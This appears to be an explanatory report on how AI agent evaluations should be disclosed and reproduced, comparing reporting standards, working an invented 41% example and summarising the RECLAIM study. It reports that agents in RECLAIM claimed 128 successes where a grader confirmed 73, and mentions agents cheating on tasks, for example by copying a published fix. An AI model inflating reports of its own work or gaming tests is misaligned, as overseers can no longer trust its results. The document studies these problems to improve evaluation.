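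Evaluators who depend on access also have a conflict of interest, since a company can decline to invite them back. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it access and free tokens. METR also labels each assessment by how involved the company was. It labelled its work on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 "Partnership", and its work on DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, "No company involvement".

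Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises more obvious doubts. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture may do the work well, but a favourable report from it would be weaker evidence than the same report from an organisation that had no other business with Anthropic.

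### Models that nobody else can run

Some experiments can't be rerun, however much the authors disclose, because the company hasn't released the model or has withdrawn it. On a strict view, their results aren't reproducible, and readers should treat them as unverified claims by the company. Sutherland took roughly this position on OpenAI's manuscripts when he advised waiting until others could use the model.

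Outsiders can't rerun an agent if its model is withheld, but they can check its results in other ways. If a laboratory releases complete run records, others can re-score them and confirm that the agent solved, say, 300 of 500 tasks. An outside evaluator can confirm that the named model produced those runs and that none are missing. Together, these checks support a claim about what happened in those 500 runs and a reasonable estimate of how the same setup would have done on similar tasks. They don't show how the model would perform with a different harness, a larger budget or an untested prompt.

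OpenAI will let Transluce test at least one internal-only model but won't let it publish the results. This is especially unfortunate because outside inspection is the only independent check the public could get on such a model. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Companies could keep more old results checkable by preserving the weights of models they withdraw, as the October practices recommend for incident investigations. An approved evaluator could then rerun a disputed test, although this would be expensive. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating leading models has risen 3-fold to 18-fold a year.

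Continued access to a model doesn't guarantee reproducibility either. Masters and colleagues describe two published scores for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Both groups used the same weights, but their programs worded the prompts and extracted the answers differently, so one gave 63.7 and the other 48.8. Neither group published the prompts and outputs a reader would need to re-score the answers.

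## The proposed standards compared, with one result disclosed in full

With a shared list of what to publish, both groups that tested LLaMA-65B would have known to release their prompts and outputs. Companies and researchers have proposed several such lists for agents and advanced models. The lists differ a good deal, largely because the people who wrote them had different claims in mind.

### Who proposed what, and for which claims

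OpenAI wrote the list at the end of the May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators who report on frontier models. It covers the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, elicitation and checks on validity, subject to security and confidentiality. OpenAI acts on parts of the list. It asks for a baseline in Codex and has given METR and Apollo access to its models' written reasoning since GPT-5. But the playbook doesn't make the full list a condition of access.

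*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets 28 criteria for company reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The team came from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the research group GovAI, and consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can get full marks if it lets readers see the flaws.

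*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed and two co-authors, 2025) uses STREAM to assess the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison shows that outsiders can use STREAM to assess reports, but it can't show whether companies follow the standard, because all three reports came out before it did.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, review agents that change something outside themselves, from a customer database to a laboratory robot. They propose a minimum of six items for every agent evaluation, with extra items for some systems. For example, a test of several cooperating agents should compare them with a strong single agent with the same total budget, and a test of a physical system should describe its calibration and safety cut-offs.

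*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, examines how much credit the model deserves when AI is claimed to have solved an open problem in mathematics. Its framework separates the Model from the Scaffold (the harness) and the World (the tools and outside information available). Its reporting template has four headings: Identity, Policy, Budget and Trace. Applying the template to public reports of solved problems showed that they lacked information needed to divide the credit.

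METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether a model could cause serious harm by acting autonomously. The protocol describes how to run the tests, so a team could follow it closely and still publish only a final number. The International Network refers evaluators to it, but METR labelled it version 0.1 and expected to improve it.

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Minimal Reproducible Evaluation Package for evaluating world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. The package fixes the version of everything in an evaluation so that others can repeat it and compare results across fields such as robotics and software. Its purpose differs from that of lists for reporting an agent's completed tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with them. The paper appeared as a preprint in April, without peer review.

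Three proposals from earlier sections should also be compared with these: the audit schema by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, rollout cards, and the Evaluation Cards by Reuel and colleagues. Evaluation Cards have the widest coverage because software fills them in from existing data, without waiting for evaluators to agree. There is little public evidence that groups other than the proposers routinely follow any of the lists.

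### What the lists ask for

In this table, a dash means that the topic is not among a proposal's main items.

| Proposal | Environment | Harness | Budget | Evaluator | Selection of runs | Run records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's list | Tasks, tool access | Harness, reasoning setting, elicitation | Turns, tokens, attempts, time, cost | Checks for cheating, leaked answers and refusals | How confirmed cheating changed the score | – |
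| Identity, Policy, Budget and Trace | "World" | "Scaffold" | "Budget" | – | – | "Trace" |
| Zhu and Cai's six items | Resets, network, credentials, effects on outsiders | Prompts, memory, tools, retries, sub-agents | Reasoning budget, cost, delays | Outcomes verified from outside | Repeated trials, human interventions | Archive of actions and files |
| STREAM | Number and type of items, one example | Model version, safeguards, elicitation | – | Scoring, graders' background and agreement | Number of runs, choice of any subset | One sample response |
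| METR's protocol | Separate tasks for tuning and testing | Tune until further gains look unlikely | At least twice the cost of human labour | Scoring guidelines for each task | Enough runs for the confidence claimed | People read unsuccessful runs |
| Audit schema | Benchmark version, tasks run, image digest | Name, version, prompt, tools, stopping rule | Tokens, money or time | Version | Passes per task, counts of failures | – |
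| Rollout cards | What the environment returned | – | – | Scoring script and version | Everything each score leaves out | Full, or marked as redacted |
| Evaluation Cards | Benchmark and subset | Harness, prompt and sampling settings | Evaluation limits | Scoring method | – | Link from score to run data |

Every list that covers a whole report includes, in some form, which model the testers used and how they elicited its performance. Any of these lists would have prompted OpenAI to name the harness used for GPT-5 mini's 71.0% result. Most also include the budget, although STREAM has no separate criterion for it.

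Other important facts appear on only one list. Only Zhu and Cai include network access and credentials, which mattered so much in the incidents of summer 2026. They also want separate counts of the tasks an agent attempted, finished, finished within the rules, and finished according to outside evidence. An agent that repairs a bug by copying the published fix would have finished the task, but perhaps not within the rules. STREAM requests the most detail about evaluators, including how far human graders agreed and whether anyone compared an automated grader with people. It also requests which results would have changed the company's conclusion and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. Those questions matter for a claim about weapons but hardly at all for a coding score.

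Judging by their main items, none of the lists includes the container's memory limit or evidence that someone tested the network block. None clearly includes a count of everything the team tried, including abandoned prompts and unpublished runs. STREAM comes closest because it includes results under alternative test conditions. A laboratory could therefore satisfy any of these lists and still publish only the best of several attempts.

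### An invented result

In this invented example, a team announces, "Our agent solves 41% of 100 repair tasks." The agent ran five times on each task, for 500 runs in total. It succeeded in 205 runs, failed in 265 and crashed in 30.

Dividing 205 by 500 gives 41%. If the team drops the crashes, it divides by 470 and gets 43.6%. Dropping the crashes is itself ambiguous, because the team could instead average the success rates of the 100 tasks. If 30 different tasks crashed once each, that average could be anywhere from 41% to 47%, depending on which tasks crashed.

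A full disclosure might look like this. The third column gives the main use of each entry. "Judgement" means the entry helps readers interpret the score, but not recalculate it or repeat the runs.

| Item | Invented entry | Main use | What the team may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | On average, one run in this setup solves 41% of these tasks; no comparison with other agents | Judgement | Nothing |
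| Tasks | All 100 tasks in version 1.2 of the set | Re-execution | The text of private tasks |
| Environment | Image digest; new container for each run; 4 GB of memory reserved, 8 GB ceiling; four processor cores | Re-execution | The image, if it contains private tasks |
| Network and credentials | Only the model's servers reachable, which an engineer tested from inside a container on 3 August; later project history removed; no live accounts | Re-execution | Passwords and internal addresses |
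| Model | Full version name, host and interface; medium effort; temperature 1; runs on 4–6 August | Re-execution | Nothing |
| Harness | Name and code revision; full prompt; shell and editor; reasoning kept; older steps summarised after 150,000 tokens; rejected requests resent up to three times; no restarts or sub-agents; unfinished work submitted | Re-execution | Source code, perhaps the exact prompt |
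| Budget | 2 million tokens, including cached ones, and one hour per run; 45 runs reached a limit; $600 in total, or $2.93 per success | Re-execution | Token use for each task |
| Evaluator | Hidden tests, version 1.2, which the agent could not reach; engineers re-marked 50 passes and 50 completed failures, and overturned 2 and 3 | Re-scoring | The tests, while the set is in use |
| Reporting rule | Successes divided by all 500 runs, with crashes counted as failures | Re-scoring | Nothing |
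| Crashes | 18 runs exceeded the memory ceiling; 12 lost contact with the model's servers | Re-scoring | Nothing |
| Run records | All 500, including crashes, with the final code from each | Re-scoring | Personal data, passwords, private task text |
| Results by task | 24 tasks solved in all five runs, 34 in some and 42 in none | Judgement | Task names |
| Cheating | A judging model searched all 500 records and flagged 3; people cleared all 3 | Judgement | Details of any working exploit |
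| Discarded work | Six prompts tried on 40 other tasks; an earlier series of 100 runs scored 35% before the team found a harness bug | Judgement | The wording of rejected prompts |
| Human help | None during runs | Judgement | Nothing |
| Interests | The team built the agent, chose the tasks and paid for the tests; no outside review | Judgement | Nothing |

The entries let a reader check the division and recalculate the score under other assumptions. The agent was hardly at fault for losing contact with the model's servers, but it may have been at fault for exceeding the memory ceiling if it installed packages it didn't need. Excluding only the 12 lost connections gives a score of 42.0%. Judging by the engineers' sample, about 8 of the 205 passes were bad repairs and about 16 of the 265 completed failures were good ones. Correcting these grading errors would raise the score to about 42.5%,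 although a sample of 100 is too small to make that figure precise.

The results by task show that the agent solved 58 of the tasks at least once but only 24 every time, so the headline "solves 41% of tasks" describes an average run. They are also needed to calculate the error bar. If the 34 mixed results are spread evenly between one and four successes, the standard error of the success rate on similar tasks is about 4.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from 33% to 49%. Treating the 500 runs as independent would give a standard error of only 2.2 points, which is too small because repeated runs at the same task tend to have similar results.

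Scores should vary less when the experiment is repeated on the *same* tasks, with two faithful executions differing by less than four points about 95% of the time. Dropping the crashed runs changes the score by only 2.6 points, so an outsider who spent $600 repeating the whole experiment couldn't tell whether the team had dropped them. Anyone with the run records could check by counting the runs.

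### Whether people would fill in such a form with care

People tend to fill in long forms carelessly. Somebody in a hurry may copy the harness version from last month's report or write "standard settings" in several boxes. Extra questions can make a report worse if they distract from the few that matter.

Precise questions make evasion easier to notice, though they don't stop an author from entering a wrong number by mistake. McCaslin and colleagues avoided questions such as "Does it describe how the test was developed?", which almost any sentence would satisfy. They preferred to ask about the question-writers' experience in the field, or whether anybody had independently reviewed the answer key. They found that a few sentences were often enough for a good answer, and supplied a three-page template. The information also has to be in the report itself, so a company can't meet a criterion by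 pointing to another paper.

A program could fill in most of the invented team's entries on the model, harness, budget and crashes. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a system for operating desktop computers and websites, with a similar program that saves files as it runs each test. One file holds the settings, others hold the outcome and any retries, and a folder stores the evidence behind each decision that a step was complete.

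Automatic capture can still leave out necessary details. *StructAgent*'s settings file, for example, records model *aliases*, short names that the software translates into actual models. Unless someone also records which model an alias pointed to on the day of the run, the name in the file will be ambiguous.

If every report uses the same machine-readable format, a program can check them. For the invented result, it could confirm that there are 500 records, that the passes, failures and crashes add up, and that the stated rule gives 41%. Reuel and colleagues already use converters that put logs from three widely used test programs, HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, into a common format. They also accept partly completed cards and show readers which fields are missing, which seems wiser than rejecting incomplete reports, at least while so few are complete.

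However, Reuel and colleagues chose not to include pilot runs or commitments made before testing, because published documents rarely mention them and requiring them would discourage people from using the cards. This is reasonable for a tool that collects existing results, but it leaves a significant gap. The cards would omit the invented team's six prompts and its earlier score of 35%, which still have to be reported elsewhere.

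Review at publication gives people a reason to disclose. A conference or leaderboard could refuse scores submitted without run records, and a reviewer could re-score a random sample of runs. If the team's evaluator had wrongly marked 25 of the 500 runs, a reviewer who re-scored 50 would have a 93% chance of finding at least one error. STREAM lets a company give secret details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them in the report. Reviewers have little time, though, and no one reviews a company's own announcement.

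The most practical arrangement is to let software record settings and outcomes, and to ask people only about what the logs don't contain. On the invented form, that is mainly the claim, the discarded work, human help and interests. Four short answers are much easier to write carefully and to review than sixteen.

### Checking a disclosure by trying it

A disclosure can look complete and still lack a detail that nobody thought to mention. One way to check for such gaps is to give the disclosure to an outsider and see whether they get the same result. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *RECLAIM*, giving machine-learning papers to AI agents to reproduce.

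The study used 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and set one target result for each, with a tolerance and a limit on computing time. For a paper on a training method called SharpZO, for instance, the target was 79.42% accuracy on one set of images. The agent received the target result, the paper, any supplement, and links to whatever the researchers had released. It did not receive the settings that produced the result and had to work them out from the published material.

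Four agents attempted each paper once, all in the same simple harness. Claude Sonnet 5 then graded the runs from their logs and saved outputs, and treated the agents' own reports as unverified. This precaution was necessary, because the agents claimed 128 successes and the grader confirmed only 73 of the 400 attempts. Three people also scored the runs without seeing the grader's marks, with one person assigned to each run. The grader's verdicts matched theirs fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82. (F1 combines two rates: how many of the grader's "reproduced" verdicts people shared, and how many of theirs it found. A perfect match scores 1.)

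| What the researchers had released | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data, but no trained model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| No code | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15% of 33 |

The 41% in the first row matches the invented agent's score only by coincidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 4 of the 33 papers without code, a drop from 14 of 34 that is unlikely to be due to chance. Missing code probably made reproduction harder, but the experiment can't isolate its effect because the three groups contain different papers and an agent without code also has more work to do.

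The low rates don't show that most of the papers were badly documented. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini agents because of cost, and stronger agents might have done better. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so many agents stopped early. In 63 runs, the main fault was that the agent implemented the method itself and never checked any part of it against the paper's figures. Salunkhe and colleagues also cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the original code. Those were different papers, but that rate suggests that patience and skill matter a great deal.

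Some of the evidence does suggest that the papers were part of the problem. The team could take the computing time needed for the target directly from only 20 of the 100 papers and had to estimate it for the other 80. For seven papers, a released settings file or model description contradicted the paper. A checklist would count those settings as disclosed, and only someone who tried to use them or compared the two documents closely would notice the conflict.

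In another 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. Nobody repeated the experiments by hand, so the cause could be the agent, chance, different hardware or an error in the paper. Until somebody finds the cause, a failed attempt is little evidence about whether the disclosure was sufficient. A success is stronger evidence that it was, though an agent may have seen the released code in training and remembered a detail that the paper omits.

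The same test would work for the invented repair result. An outsider would run the agent 500 times, using the disclosure and the tasks but no help from the team. Both sides should agree beforehand that a difference of up to four points counts as a match. The outsider should also list every setting they had to guess, because two different setups can produce the same score by luck. The team should then add those settings to its disclosure.
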